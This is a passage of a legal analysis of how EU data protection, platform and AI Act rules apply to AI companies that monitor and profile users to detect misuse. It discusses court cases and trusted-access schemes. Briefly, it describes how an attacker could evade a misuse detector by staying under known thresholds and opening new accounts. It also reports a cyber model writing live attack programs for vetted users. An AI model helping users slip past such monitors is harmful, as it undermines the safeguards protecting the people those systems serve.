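No EU law appears to specify which data a company may use to judge whether someone will misuse an AI model. The Consumer Credit Directive sets such rules for lenders, and anti-money-laundering law sets them for banks. The 2026 amendment to the AI Act encourages abuse detection but leaves the handling of users' data to privacy and data protection law.

An AI company must therefore decide for itself whether a user's location, payment history or old conversations are relevant to a particular danger, and it finds out only later whether a regulator agrees. A company that fears breaking the law may ignore useful evidence, while a careless one may collect everything and justify it as a safety measure.

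Legislators could list the information companies may use to detect misuse, but this would be harder than writing such a list for lenders. Income and debts have been relevant to loans for centuries, whereas the signs of AI misuse change with each new model, and a detailed public list would help attackers avoid detection. A list of what companies may *not* use would stay useful for longer. It could rule out ethnic origin, health conversations unrelated to any threat, and profiles bought from data brokers, much as the credit rules bar lenders from using social network data. A company would still have to work out what three weeks of questions about industrial controllers mean, but it would know what other information it could not use against the person asking.

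## What do data protection and platform law add?

An AI company can comply with the social scoring ban and still treat the water engineer unlawfully. Suppose it uses only the engineer's own chats and withholds only help with security code, for a few days. The ban probably allows that. But if the company then keeps all those chats for ten years in case they prove useful, it breaks the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. If it never tells the engineer why the help stopped, it may also break the Digital Services Act. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that scoring that falls outside the AI Act's ban must still comply with the GDPR.

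The GDPR's general rules apply when a company chooses data for judging misuse, and the company must be able to prove that it followed them.

### The rules for keeping a risk profile

Under the GDPR, a company may process personal data only if it has one of six legal bases. To screen users for misuse, it would usually rely on its "legitimate interests". The company must then have a legitimate aim and need the data to achieve it, and the user's interests and rights must not outweigh that aim. The aim is easy to establish because the GDPR's recitals accept fraud prevention and network security as legitimate interests. Showing that the data is necessary is harder, because if three months of chat history reveal nearly as many attackers as three years do, the company will struggle to justify using the older data.

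A user can object to processing on this basis, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. Attackers can object too, so companies will often refuse. But the engineer could use an objection to make the company consider their individual circumstances, such as their job at the water company.

Consent would be a poor alternative, because users can withdraw it and the dangerous ones presumably would.

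The principle of purpose limitation requires a company to collect data for specified purposes and not reuse it in ways incompatible with them. This resembles the "unrelated context" part of the social scoring ban, but it applies even if nobody is scored or treated badly. For example, if a user gives a phone number to secure an account, it is probably unlawful for the company to use it to target adverts, even if the user suffers no harm.

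The company must also process only data that is relevant and necessary (data minimisation), keep it accurate, and delete or anonymise it once it is no longer needed for the purpose. The accuracy requirement is hard to apply to a label like "possible cyber risk", which may fairly summarise a monitor's output and still be wrong about the engineer. If the company leaves the label unchanged after the engineer has shown that the work is legitimate, it is keeping a record it has reason to think misleading.

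Chat monitoring is hardest to reconcile with the GDPR's rules on special categories of data. These prohibit processing data about health, religion, political opinions, sex life and some other subjects unless a specific exception applies. People discuss all of these with chatbots, so a monitor that reads whole conversations will process such data even if that is not its purpose. OpenAI's safety summaries about suicide and self-harm almost certainly contain health data. One possible exception is explicit consent, but it is hard to rely on for a note that the user may not know exists. Another covers substantial public interest, but only on the basis of EU or national law. The available exceptions fit suicide monitoring badly, although it would be perverse if the GDPR stopped a company from noticing that someone is suicidal.

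A separate rule allows private companies to process data about criminal convictions and offences only if EU or national law authorises it. It is unclear how far this rule applies to suspicions. It probably doesn't cover a note that a user "asked about bypassing a login", but it might cover a shared list of "confirmed hackers".

### Decisions made by software alone

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, including profiling, if they have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. Such a decision is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract with that person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person have a human intervene, give their side and contest the decision.

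The law's recitals list the security and reliability of a service among the reasons legislators may authorise automated decisions. So the EU or a member state could pass a law authorising such decisions by AI companies that screen users, but it would have to include safeguards for those users.

Article 22 would help the engineer only if the restriction came from the monitor alone and losing help with security code affected the engineer significantly. A hobbyist who has to wait a week to finish a project would probably not meet the second condition, but a freelance tester who loses a client might. The social scoring ban does not require the effect to be significant.

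### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is a German company that tells banks and other businesses how creditworthy people are. It places each person in a group of people with similar characteristics and uses the group's past behaviour to estimate the probability that the person will, for example, repay a loan. This probability is the person's score.

A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its methods but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions.

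The data protection authority in the state of Hesse sided with SCHUFA. OQ went to court, and the case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interpreted Article 22 for the first time, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023).

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that producing a SCHUFA credit score was itself an automated decision. It read Article 22 of the GDPR as requiring a decision, based solely on automated processing, that has a legal or similarly significant effect. The CJEU interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. On the second condition, nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling. On the third, the German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low.

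The judges also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, OQ could not have demanded a full explanation from SCHUFA. She could have asked the bank, but it generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Companies could then have avoided explaining a decision by dividing it between them.

The CJEU added that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so a company can break it even if nobody complains.

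The holding applies only where the score plays a "determining role" in the lender's decision. This seems a stricter test than the "sufficiently important role" that the European Commission uses for the causal link in the social scoring ban.

### A risk score from a verification vendor

Suppose a vendor screens applicants for an AI company's trusted access programme. It compares each applicant's selfie with their passport photo, checks their phone and internet address, and returns a risk score from 0 to 100. The AI company automatically rejects everyone who scores above 70. A freelance security tester scores 74, perhaps because of a new phone and a shared office network, and loses a contract that required the programme's restricted model.

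The vendor is in nearly the same position as SCHUFA. Article 22 applies to it even if its customer chose the cut-off, because the vendor's score determines the outcome. *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, by the law firm Bristows, concludes more generally that the judgment extends Article 22 to service providers that generate scores.

SCHUFA was a "controller" under the GDPR because it decided for itself how and why to score people. A verification vendor may be only a "processor", which handles data on a customer's instructions. If so, the AI company is responsible for the decision and has to get enough information from the vendor to explain it. A vendor is harder to classify as a processor if it reuses what it learns about one customer's applicants to score another's.

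The result would change if the AI company's staff examined every application and regularly accepted people who scored 74, or if the vendor reported only whether the selfie matched the passport. A failed match may block an applicant, but they can usually see what went wrong and try again with a better photo.

German law at the time had a rule that could apply to such a vendor. Companies could use predictions of a person's future behaviour to decide on a contract only if the data was demonstrably relevant under a scientifically recognised statistical method. The rule also barred scores based only on addresses. An AI company would have trouble showing that its data was relevant to a score for malicious intent, since hardly any validated data exists. However, the German court that referred OQ's case seriously doubted that the rule was compatible with the GDPR.

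### What the company must explain

When Article 22 applies, a person can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing ten euros a month because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet suggested she might not pay.

The company that made the assessment must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. A complex formula is not enough, because few people could understand it. Explaining how far different data would have changed the result may be enough. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the Commission's guidelines on the AI Act do not mention this judgment, although the judgment clarifies the law on scoring.

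A good explanation for the engineer might be that the monitor gave most weight to four questions about getting past one controller's login and would not have applied the label without them. "We detected activity that violates our policies" would not be enough of an explanation.

Companies often answer that their methods are trade secrets, but the CJEU ruled that they cannot decide this for themselves. A company must give the information it claims is secret to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. National law cannot automatically exclude trade secrets from the right of access.

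AI companies have a better reason for secrecy than most lenders. If an attacker learns that four questions about one login trigger a label, the attacker can ask three and open a new account. The judgment did not concern this problem, but the same procedure could handle it. The right of access must not harm the rights of other people, and residents who depend on a water plant have an interest in its safety. The company could tell the engineer which conversations mattered and show the exact thresholds only to the authority. National laws may also restrict access where necessary to prevent crime. The company would still have to tell the engineer something, because an honest user needs to know the main reason for a label to correct a mistake, while an attacker benefits mostly from the details.

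### The Uber and Ola drivers

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied these rules to decisions that closely resemble account restrictions. Four drivers challenged Uber for deactivating their accounts after its systems flagged suspected fraud. Uber replied that its staff had reviewed the cases.

The court ruled for three of the four drivers, according to *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026). Uber had deactivated their accounts without hearing from them first. It also had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the automated result, so the court was not satisfied that the reviewers' involvement was meaningful. The effect of deactivation was easy to recognise as significant because the drivers' livelihoods depended on their accounts.

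An AI company that claims humans review its bans should expect the same scrutiny. The reviewer needs to see the actual conversations, be able to reject the software's flag, and preferably hear from the user. A log showing that an employee clicked "confirm" on the engineer's case would not help the company much.

In related cases, drivers asked Uber and Ola, an Indian competitor, for their data and for explanations of the systems that managed them. Ola gave each driver a "fraud probability score", which is about as close to an AI company's risk profile as any case has come. The court treated the score as part of automated decision-making because Ola used it when allocating rides. A driver with a bad score could lose income even if Ola never accused them of fraud. The court ordered Ola to explain the main factors behind the score and their role, and found that withholding this information as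 a trade secret was disproportionate.

The Ola ruling matters most for restrictions that users aren't told about. If an AI company sends a user's requests to a weaker model because of a hidden score, it could face the same demand for an explanation, even if it never bans them. The user would still have to show a significant effect. A slightly worse answer about a recipe clearly isn't one, but a programmer's tools working badly for a month might be.

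### Has the EU changed Article 22?

As of early December 2026, EU legislators have not adopted the Digital Omnibus, a proposal that would amend the GDPR. A separate law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act and took effect in July.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 to permit automated decisions under certain conditions instead of prohibiting them with exceptions. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, opposed this. A draft compromise among the member states then appeared to drop the new structure, and EDRi welcomed that change in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

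The June draft of the member states' position, the Council of the European Union's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), keeps a smaller change that would let an automated decision count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. Uber could then argue more easily that it needed automated fraud detection to run its service, and so could an AI company. But the drivers would keep their right to reach a human and contest the decision, so a sham review would still be a legal problem.

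The same draft would let companies refuse access requests from people who abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data. An AI company might use this to refuse an attacker who files requests to find out how its detector works, but it could also use it to refuse the engineer. The Uber and Ola drivers used access requests to get information that became important to their claims. The researchers whose study Turki describes fear that companies could more easily resist requests made to gather evidence for a dispute.

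The draft also includes an exception for biometric identity checks, but only if the biometric data, or the means of checking it, stays under the person's sole control. A face template that Persona holds on its own platform would not easily meet that condition.

The member states agreed their final position on 21 October, according to the Council of the European Union's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that negotiations cannot start until the European Parliament settles its own position. In late November, the responsible commissioner was still discussing the package as a proposal, according to Duball's *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates* (2026). A company that designs its screening around the new wording therefore takes a risk.

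### The restriction of Danny Mekić's account

A user can also win under several laws at once. In October 2023 the social network X made the account of Danny Mekić, a Dutch technology lawyer, harder to find. Mekić had posted about an EU proposal on detecting child sexual abuse material, and X's systems had wrongly linked the post to child sexual exploitation. X did not tell him about the restriction, and its first replies to his questions explained little.

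The Amsterdam District Court decided two cases in Mekić's favour in July 2024. The first concerned his paid subscription. X relied on a contract term that let it limit access to the service as it saw fit. The court found the term unfair to consumers, so X had broken the contract by delivering less than he had paid for. The court also found that X had breached the Digital Services Act by not giving him a proper statement of reasons or an effective way to contact it.

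In the second case, the court held that the restriction was an automated decision under Article 22. X had not shown that a human was meaningfully involved. Mekić used the account professionally, so becoming harder to find affected him significantly, even though he could still log in and post. X therefore had to give him his data and explain the decision.

The social scoring ban played no part in either case because it did not yet exist. For a user like Mekić, data protection and platform law were more useful than the ban would have been, because he had to prove only that X had restricted him without a proper explanation, not that it had treated him disproportionately.

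### Reasons and complaints under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act imposes more duties on some services than on others, but every service it covers must describe its restrictions in its terms, including any automated decision-making. It must also apply those restrictions diligently, objectively and proportionately, with regard for users' fundamental rights.

Hosting services, which store information for users, must also give reasons when they restrict someone over illegal content or a breach of the service's terms. This covers suspending or closing an account as well as removing a post. Article 17 requires them to state the facts behind the decision, the rule the user broke, whether software was involved and how to challenge the result. The statement must be as precise as reasonably possible in the circumstances, which gives a company some room to protect its detection methods.

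Online platforms, which also spread users' information to the public, must let users complain free of charge for at least six months after a decision. Qualified staff must supervise the outcome, so a platform can't leave complaints entirely to software. Users may also take the dispute to a certified outside body, but its decisions do not bind the platform. Small companies are generally exempt from these duties and from Article 23, the rule on suspending repeat offenders.

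Article 17 of the Digital Services Act requires a company to give reasons when it restricts a user because their content was illegal or broke its rules. The engineer's questions were not illegal and broke no rules. If the AI company says it acted on a risk profile's prediction rather than a breach, it may not owe a statement of reasons, so an innocent user could have a weaker right to an explanation than a guilty one. A court might avoid this by treating a restriction for "suspected misuse" as enforcement of the company's terms, which it usually is. Otherwise the engineer would have to rely on the GDPR for an explanation.

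### Does the Digital Services Act cover ChatGPT?

It probably covers parts of ChatGPT, but it may not cover the part the engineer used. Legislators wrote the law for services that carry, store or publish what users provide, but a chatbot mostly generates its own answers.

ChatGPT stores chat histories and uploaded files, which looks like hosting. If so, OpenAI would owe users a statement of reasons when it closes their accounts for breaking its rules. OpenAI could reply that storage is incidental to a service whose real purpose is generating text. That is reasonable, but email and cloud storage are also private, and a service can be a host without publishing anything.

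The duty to hear complaints is harder to apply, because a private chat does not spread anything to the public. A public directory of user-built chatbots is much closer to an online platform. A user might therefore have a right to complain if OpenAI removed a chatbot from the directory, but not if the company stopped answering their questions in a private chat.

The European Commission can designate a search engine as "very large" once it has an average of 45 million monthly users in the EU, and in early 2026 it was assessing whether to designate ChatGPT's search function. OpenAI reported that the function averaged about 120 million monthly EU users in the six months to September 2025, up from about 41 million in the six months to March. Designation would require OpenAI to assess and reduce risks to society, including risks to fundamental rights, and to undergo independent audits. But the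 duties to give reasons and hear complaints apply to hosts and platforms, so designation as a search engine would not by itself give the engineer a right to reasons or to have a complaint heard.

Until a court or the Commission settles which features of an AI service count as a platform, an AI company would be wise to give all users reasons for its decisions and hear their complaints. The GDPR already requires it to let users contest significant automated decisions, and running one procedure for everyone is probably cheaper than arguing about each feature.

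### One restriction under each law

The table applies each law to the engineer's restriction.

| Law | What a court would have to decide | Likely result for the engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Social scoring ban | Whether the data or penalty belonged to an unrelated context, or the treatment was unjustified or disproportionate | Lawful if the limit is short and ends once the engineer proves the job is real |
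| Crime prediction ban | Whether software predicted a crime solely from a profile or personality traits | Probably lawful, because the monitor relied on specific messages |
| GDPR principles | Whether the company had a legal basis and needed this data, for this purpose and for this long | Depends on how long it keeps the chats and whether it used sensitive ones |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Whether software alone made a decision with a significant effect | Restricted if nobody properly reviewed the label and the engineer's work suffered |
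| GDPR right of access | Whether the engineer can understand how the data led to the result | A generic reply is not enough if Article 22 applies |
| Digital Services Act, reasons | Whether a host restricted a user for illegal or rule-breaking content without a clear statement | Uncertain, because the engineer broke no rule |
| Digital Services Act, complaints | Whether an online platform offered a free complaint procedure with qualified staff | Probably no right to one for a private chat |
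| Consumer contract law | Whether a fair contract term allowed the restriction | A term allowing any restriction may be unfair, but only a consumer can rely on this |

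## What would a company have to show to stay on the lawful side?

If a regulator investigated the water engineer's label, the AI company would have to do much of the explaining. In paragraph 171 of its guidelines, the European Commission expects the provider and the deployer, each within its own responsibilities, to demonstrate that the practice is "legitimate and justified". They would have to explain how the system works and where its data comes from, and show that:

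- they process only data related to the social context in which they use the score
- they collected the data lawfully
- the system performs as intended
- any bad treatment that results is justified and proportionate.

For the first two points, the company could list every data source the monitor uses, the legal basis for using it, and how it relates to a particular danger. The list would be most convincing if the company wrote it before building the monitor, because people can find a reason to use almost any data afterwards.

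The third point is harder to show. If the company built the monitor to find people who are planning attacks, it needs to know how many of the people it flagged were planning one, and it usually doesn't know. It could offer indirect evidence, such as how often reviewers reject flags, how often appeals succeed, and how many security professionals the monitor flags by mistake in a test. Or it could claim only that the monitor finds conversations about getting past controller logins, which is easy to check because staff can read the conversations. But that narrower claim can support only a mild restriction.

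For the fourth point, the company needs a short record of each restriction, covering what the user did, what danger the company feared, which milder measures it considered and when the restriction ends. It also has to delete chats it no longer needs, so it can't keep everything in case a regulator asks. It could keep the few messages that led to a restriction while the restriction lasts, and only statistics after that.

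If a vendor built the monitor, the vendor would explain the design and error rates, and the AI company would explain what data it supplied and how it used the labels. An AI company that buys labels with no right to learn how the vendor produces them would struggle to give its part of the explanation.

It is unclear whether a court would hold a company strictly to this burden. The guidelines are not binding, and Article 5(1)(c) doesn't assign the burden of proof. The Commission also says the prohibitions should be interpreted narrowly because they carry the highest fines. A court reviewing a fine might therefore require the regulator to prove the breach. But the regulator would ask for the company's documents long before that, and having none would make a poor impression.

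### Who enforces the ban

Enforcement of the Article 5 prohibitions began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The 2025 guidelines had described enforcement as the responsibility of national authorities, and of the European Data Protection Supervisor for the EU's own institutions. The Commission's AI Office is now responsible for a large part of it, supervising AI systems that come from the same provider as the general-purpose model they are built on, and systems built into very large online platforms or search engines.

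The AI Office would probably handle the case if the engineer's AI company built its monitor on its own chatbot model, but a national authority probably would if the company licensed a separate classifier from a vendor. Some countries divide enforcement among several authorities. In Denmark, the digital agency Digitaliseringsstyrelsen enforces the social scoring ban and the data protection authority enforces the ban on crime prediction, so a complaint there about a "likely attacker" label could involve both.

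Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to a national authority, even if the practice didn't affect them. The AI Office has an online complaint tool for the systems it supervises, and another for whistleblowers who work with AI providers. Whistleblowers could be especially useful here because employees see the risk profiles that users rarely see themselves.

A company that breaks the ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. The same conduct could also bring a separate GDPR fine of up to €20 million or 4% of turnover. The Commission notes that scoring consumers may also be an unfair commercial practice.

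The authorities may not have the staff to investigate many complaints, and they are unlikely to start with one from an engineer who lost an AI's help with security code. The unit that evaluates advanced models for the EU had 36 people when enforcement began, Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). In March 2026, seven months after the deadline for member states to name their authorities, the official list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 countries, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026).

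### Has anyone applied it?

No authority or court appears to have applied the social scoring ban by early December 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum found no announced action in the spring, and the cases since then concern other prohibitions or don't specify one.

Denmark's agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, has at least completed its first inspections for prohibited AI practices, according to its *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026). Telemarketing was among the industries it inspected. The agency is responsible for several of the Article 5 bans, so the inspections may not have covered social scoring.

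An Italian case is more informative, although it concerns the ban on inferring emotions at work. PPC Land (2026) reported that Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, had issued a warning to the start-up Myndoor. Myndoor's software estimates how stressed employees are from their Slack and Microsoft Teams messages, if they choose to activate it. If at least ten people were using it, the employer could get a weekly report on the whole workforce that named nobody.

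Only one employer had received a report, and could not have identified anyone from it. The Garante therefore found too little evidence of an actual violation and imposed no fine. But it could not rule out that a future employer would work out who was stressed, so it told Myndoor to take technical and organisational measures to prevent employers from learning this, even indirectly.

PPC Land thought that passing stress ratings to employers also closely fits the pattern of social scoring, but the Garante relied on data protection law, employment law and the emotion ban. The case still suggests that if an AI company promised never to share its safety labels with its advertising or recruitment teams, a regulator might ask whether those teams could access them anyway.

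### Could the company profile people less?

A restriction is disproportionate if a milder measure would work as well, so a company should expect a regulator to ask why it profiles users at all.

A company could judge requests instead of people. A filter that checks each message without storing it protects users' privacy and produces no score, so the ban doesn't apply. But it misses many people who split a harmful task across several chats, as Isak and Dressman's experiment showed. It also can't take the engineer's history into account. Security testers whose questions always sound dangerous would keep getting refusals, whatever they had shown the company before.

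A company could also withhold its riskiest capabilities from everyone. Users then wouldn't have to show a passport, and no one would be treated worse than anyone else. But people with a good reason to use those capabilities would lose them too, and determined attackers may switch to another company's model or one they can run on their own computers.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives two examples that show how much defenders would lose. In the first, a user asked for a working demonstration of a published software flaw, which a defender might need to check that a repair had worked. The standard model refused and offered safer help, such as a tool for finding vulnerable versions. The same model wrote the demonstration for a user with trusted access. In the second, the user asked to run the attack against a live website. The model refused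 even with trusted access. The specialised GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote a program for attacking live targets and tested it by breaking into a local test service.

Even for approved defenders, OpenAI's safeguards still blocked stealing passwords, deploying malware and breaking into other people's systems. Limits like these reduce the need for profiling, because a company doesn't have to know as much about trusted users when it restricts what they can do. They seem a sensible place to start, even for a company that also intends to vet people.

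### Vouching for biologists

Someone other than the AI company could do the vetting. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes this for biological AI tools, such as models that design proteins. Feldman and colleagues argue that judging requests works badly in biology because nobody can reliably predict whether a new protein will be harmful. Software can compare a design with known pathogens, but a dangerous design that resembles none of them will pass. They would therefore focus on who the user is, with three tiers of checks adapted from banks' anti-money-laundering rules.

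In the first tier, researchers apply through their university, hospital, company or government laboratory, which confirms their identity and job and vouches for the planned use. The company that hosts the model decides which institutions to trust. It might consider whether an institution has a biosafety committee, has followed the rules in the past, and receives federal research money that comes with oversight. The requirements rise with the model's danger, so access to a small protein model would require much less than access to one that can design a whole genome.

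The host would also turn away anyone convicted under biological weapons laws, and people and organisations on US government lists of sanctioned parties, terrorist groups and restricted trading partners. Feldman and colleagues prefer such lists to subjective judgements of trustworthiness.

The second tier screens what the model produces. If a design resembles part of a pathogen, the host can freeze it and compare it with the researcher's declared purpose. Someone developing an influenza vaccine has an obvious reason to generate influenza-like sequences and could continue after a review. Someone who had said they were analysing mitochondrial genomes would face more questions.

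The third tier checks for patterns over time, such as repeated flagged designs or use that doesn't match the declared research. When enough signals accumulate, a person reviews the case, and only a person can suspend or revoke access.

A host could then penalise the institution as well as the user. An institution that kept vouching for people who misused the tool could lose access for all its researchers. Hosts would also share lists of the people and institutions they had excluded, so that those excluded could not move to a competitor.

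Feldman and colleagues admit that their scheme doesn't work for models that anyone can download, that a hostile state could set up a fake institute, and that a real scientist with bad intentions could avoid notice by going slowly. They report no trial of the design, so it is unknown how many dangerous users it would stop or how many harmless ones it would flag.

Independent researchers could take part only if an institution sponsored them and accepted responsibility for them. Feldman and colleagues would count a refusal to sponsor someone as "an additional signal of perceived risk". This is a mistake, because a university may refuse because it lacks time, fears being blamed, or has never heard of the applicant. A retired biologist with few contacts would be rated a higher risk after each such refusal.

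Much of the scheme would be safe under the social scoring ban. The ban covers only AI systems, so it does not apply to a biosafety officer reading an application, and screening one design at a time does not score anyone. The third tier does produce a score if AI software adds up the signals. But comparing a researcher's work with their declared purpose is a good way to keep the data relevant, and a human reviews the case before any penalty.

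The shared lists and collective penalties would be harder to defend. If AI scores of individual researchers led a host to cut off a whole university, colleagues who had done nothing wrong would lose their tools. A wrongly excluded biologist would also be shut out by every host on the list, and Feldman and colleagues leave each host to work out appeals. They write that access "is a privilege, not a right", but the ban covers worse treatment that results from a score and is unjustified or disproportionate, even if the person had no right to the service.

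The proposal would also be hard to extend to chatbots. Few people outside institutions need a model that designs genomes, and Feldman and colleagues distinguish such tools from general-purpose language models. The water company could vouch for its engineer, but most people who ask a chatbot for help with code have nobody to vouch for them.

### Proving one fact

An institution that vouches for someone normally tells the AI company who they are, but it doesn't have to. A professional body could issue the engineer a digital credential confirming that they are a qualified security tester. With suitable cryptography, the engineer could prove to the AI company that they hold a valid credential without revealing their name, their employer or the credential itself.

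A well-designed credential could also give each company a different pseudonym for the same person. If the AI company banned the engineer, it would recognise the pseudonym when the engineer tried to open a new account. But it couldn't match that pseudonym with the one a competitor or bank received, so the companies couldn't combine their records into a general profile.

Such a credential protects users' privacy better than a passport scan and gives the company more relevant information than a name. However, a qualified tester can still attack someone, and people can lend their credentials or have them stolen. The company also couldn't give the police the name of a user who threatened a water plant unless someone kept a way to reveal it in serious cases. Keeping one would weaken the privacy that made the credential attractive.

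The credential excludes anyone whom no recognised body will certify, including many self-taught testers. Someone also has to build the system. A 2024 EU law requires member states to offer residents a digital identity wallet that lets them disclose selected facts about themselves. A wallet could prove that someone is an adult, but it would help the engineer only if an issuer of professional credentials took part. Until one does, an AI company can fairly say that this milder measure isn't available for security work, though it would have a weaker excuse for not using it to check ages.

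### The argument over identity checks

AI companies argue that knowing who their users are lets them restrict people less. OpenAI made this case in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), when it was expanding its trusted access programme to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. It argued that if it knew nothing about its users, it would have to refuse defenders' requests along with attackers'. It wanted to base access on "clear, objective criteria", such as identity verification, and to automate the process over time, because it didn't think it should decide centrally "who gets to defend themselves".

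The examples involving the published software flaw support OpenAI, since the verified user got help that an anonymous user could not. But in OpenAI's later tests of advanced techniques, users approved for Daybreak Blue had hardly more requests accepted than users with no approval. An individual who handed over a passport hoping to do that kind of work gained very little.

Objective criteria can still exclude the wrong people. For example, an automated passport check would reject a refugee who has no accepted document but admit an attacker who has a valid one.

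Privacy advocates fear that checks introduced for a few dangerous tools will spread until nobody can use a service anonymously. The digital rights group EFF has long opposed laws that make people prove their age online, partly because adults have to identify themselves too. This objection applies to chatbots too, perhaps more strongly. Someone who wants to ask about leaving a violent partner, a possible pregnancy or wrongdoing at work may not ask if the question is stored next to a copy of their passport.

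Identity checks can spread, as they did in South Korea. From 2007, large websites had to verify the identity of people who posted comments, and in 2009 the government extended the rule to smaller sites. The Constitutional Court struck it down in 2012. But those checks were required by law and applied to public posts, whereas AI companies mostly choose which users to check and have a commercial reason not to drive customers away.

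Verification can also lead to more monitoring. OpenAI warned that it might limit access to its more permissive models for customers who use "zero data retention", which means OpenAI doesn't keep their data. The company has a sensible reason, since it can't detect misuse it can't see. But a security firm with confidential clients might have to choose between the more permissive models and zero data retention.

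Both arguments depend on what happens to people who don't verify. A company could test this by sending the same ordinary requests from unverified accounts before and after each rule change, and publishing how many the model refused. If refusals stayed level, verification would be an extra for people who want more, but if they rose, the critics would have good evidence that ordinary use was starting to require an identity check.

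A company that required a passport from every user but scored nobody would end anonymous use of its service without breaking the social scoring ban in Article 5(1)(c) of the AI Act. People who want to prevent that would do better to rely on data protection law, which requires the company to show that it needs the data.

### One researcher, two schemes

Suppose a freelance security researcher is testing routers for a client, with the client's written permission. For three weeks the researcher asks a chatbot how to break into one router model. Two AI companies could respond very differently.

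The first company runs a narrow scheme. Its monitor uses only the researcher's chats on the service and checks them only for signs of attacks on computer systems. It labels the account "repeated requests to break into one router model", and the label expires after 30 days. A trained reviewer reads the messages and withholds code for breaking into systems, but nothing else. The company tells the researcher why. The researcher can appeal, and the client's letter would end the restriction.

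The second company's monitor also takes in the researcher's social media posts and performance reviews from a former employer. It produces a general trust score from 0 to 100 that never expires. The researcher scores 31, partly because of angry posts about politics and one poor review, and the software closes the account. The company also shares the score with a recruitment website, which stops recommending the researcher to employers.

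All the schemes meet the first four conditions of the ban. Each company uses an AI system, assesses people over weeks or longer, relies on their behaviour or personal characteristics, and produces a score, whether a label or a number.

The narrow scheme meets the fifth condition because the data and the restriction both concern security work on the same service. The broad scheme fails it in two ways, because political posts and a job review affect the researcher's use of a chatbot, and chats about routers affect their chances of finding work.

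The two schemes also differ in proportionality. An innocent user loses one kind of help for at most 30 days under the narrow scheme, but permanently loses the whole service under the broad one, over work the client had authorised. The narrow scheme is therefore probably lawful, and the broad one is almost certainly prohibited.

The table changes one feature of the narrow scheme at a time and leaves the rest as it was.

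| Change to the narrow scheme | Does it become unlawful under the ban? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Add all the researcher's social media posts | Probably | Most of the posts have no apparent connection with computer attacks |
| Add the former employer's reviews | Probably | The Commission treats performance at work as unrelated data in its example about benefit fraud |
| Ask the client to confirm the permission | No | The fact is relevant and helps to clear the researcher |
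| Replace the label with a general trust score | Not by itself | The data and the restriction are the same, but a low number is harder to justify than a specific finding |
| Keep the label and the restriction for good | Probably | The restriction would continue after the client's letter had removed the reason for it |
| Remove the human reviewer | Not by itself | Mistakes become more likely, and the GDPR may forbid the decision if it affects the researcher significantly |
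| Remove the appeal | Possibly | A harmless researcher would have to wait 30 days for no good reason |
| Close the whole account | Probably | Withholding one kind of code already removes most of the danger |
| Share the label with the recruitment website | Almost certainly | The penalty moves to an unrelated part of the researcher's life |
| Judge each message separately and keep nothing | No | The company no longer assesses the researcher over a period of time |

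One change can therefore make the narrow scheme unlawful, while the broad scheme would need more than one change to become lawful. If the second company stopped sharing the score, it would still be closing an account because of political posts and a job review. If it stopped using that data but kept sharing the score, the recruitment website would still be punishing the researcher for chats about routers. If it made both changes, the researcher would still have permanently lost access to the whole service despite breaking no rule.

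The company would have to fix the data, the sharing of the score and the penalty together. A human reviewer or an appeals form would help only if the reviewer or whoever handles the appeal could reopen the account, ignore the irrelevant data and get the score withdrawn from the recruitment website.
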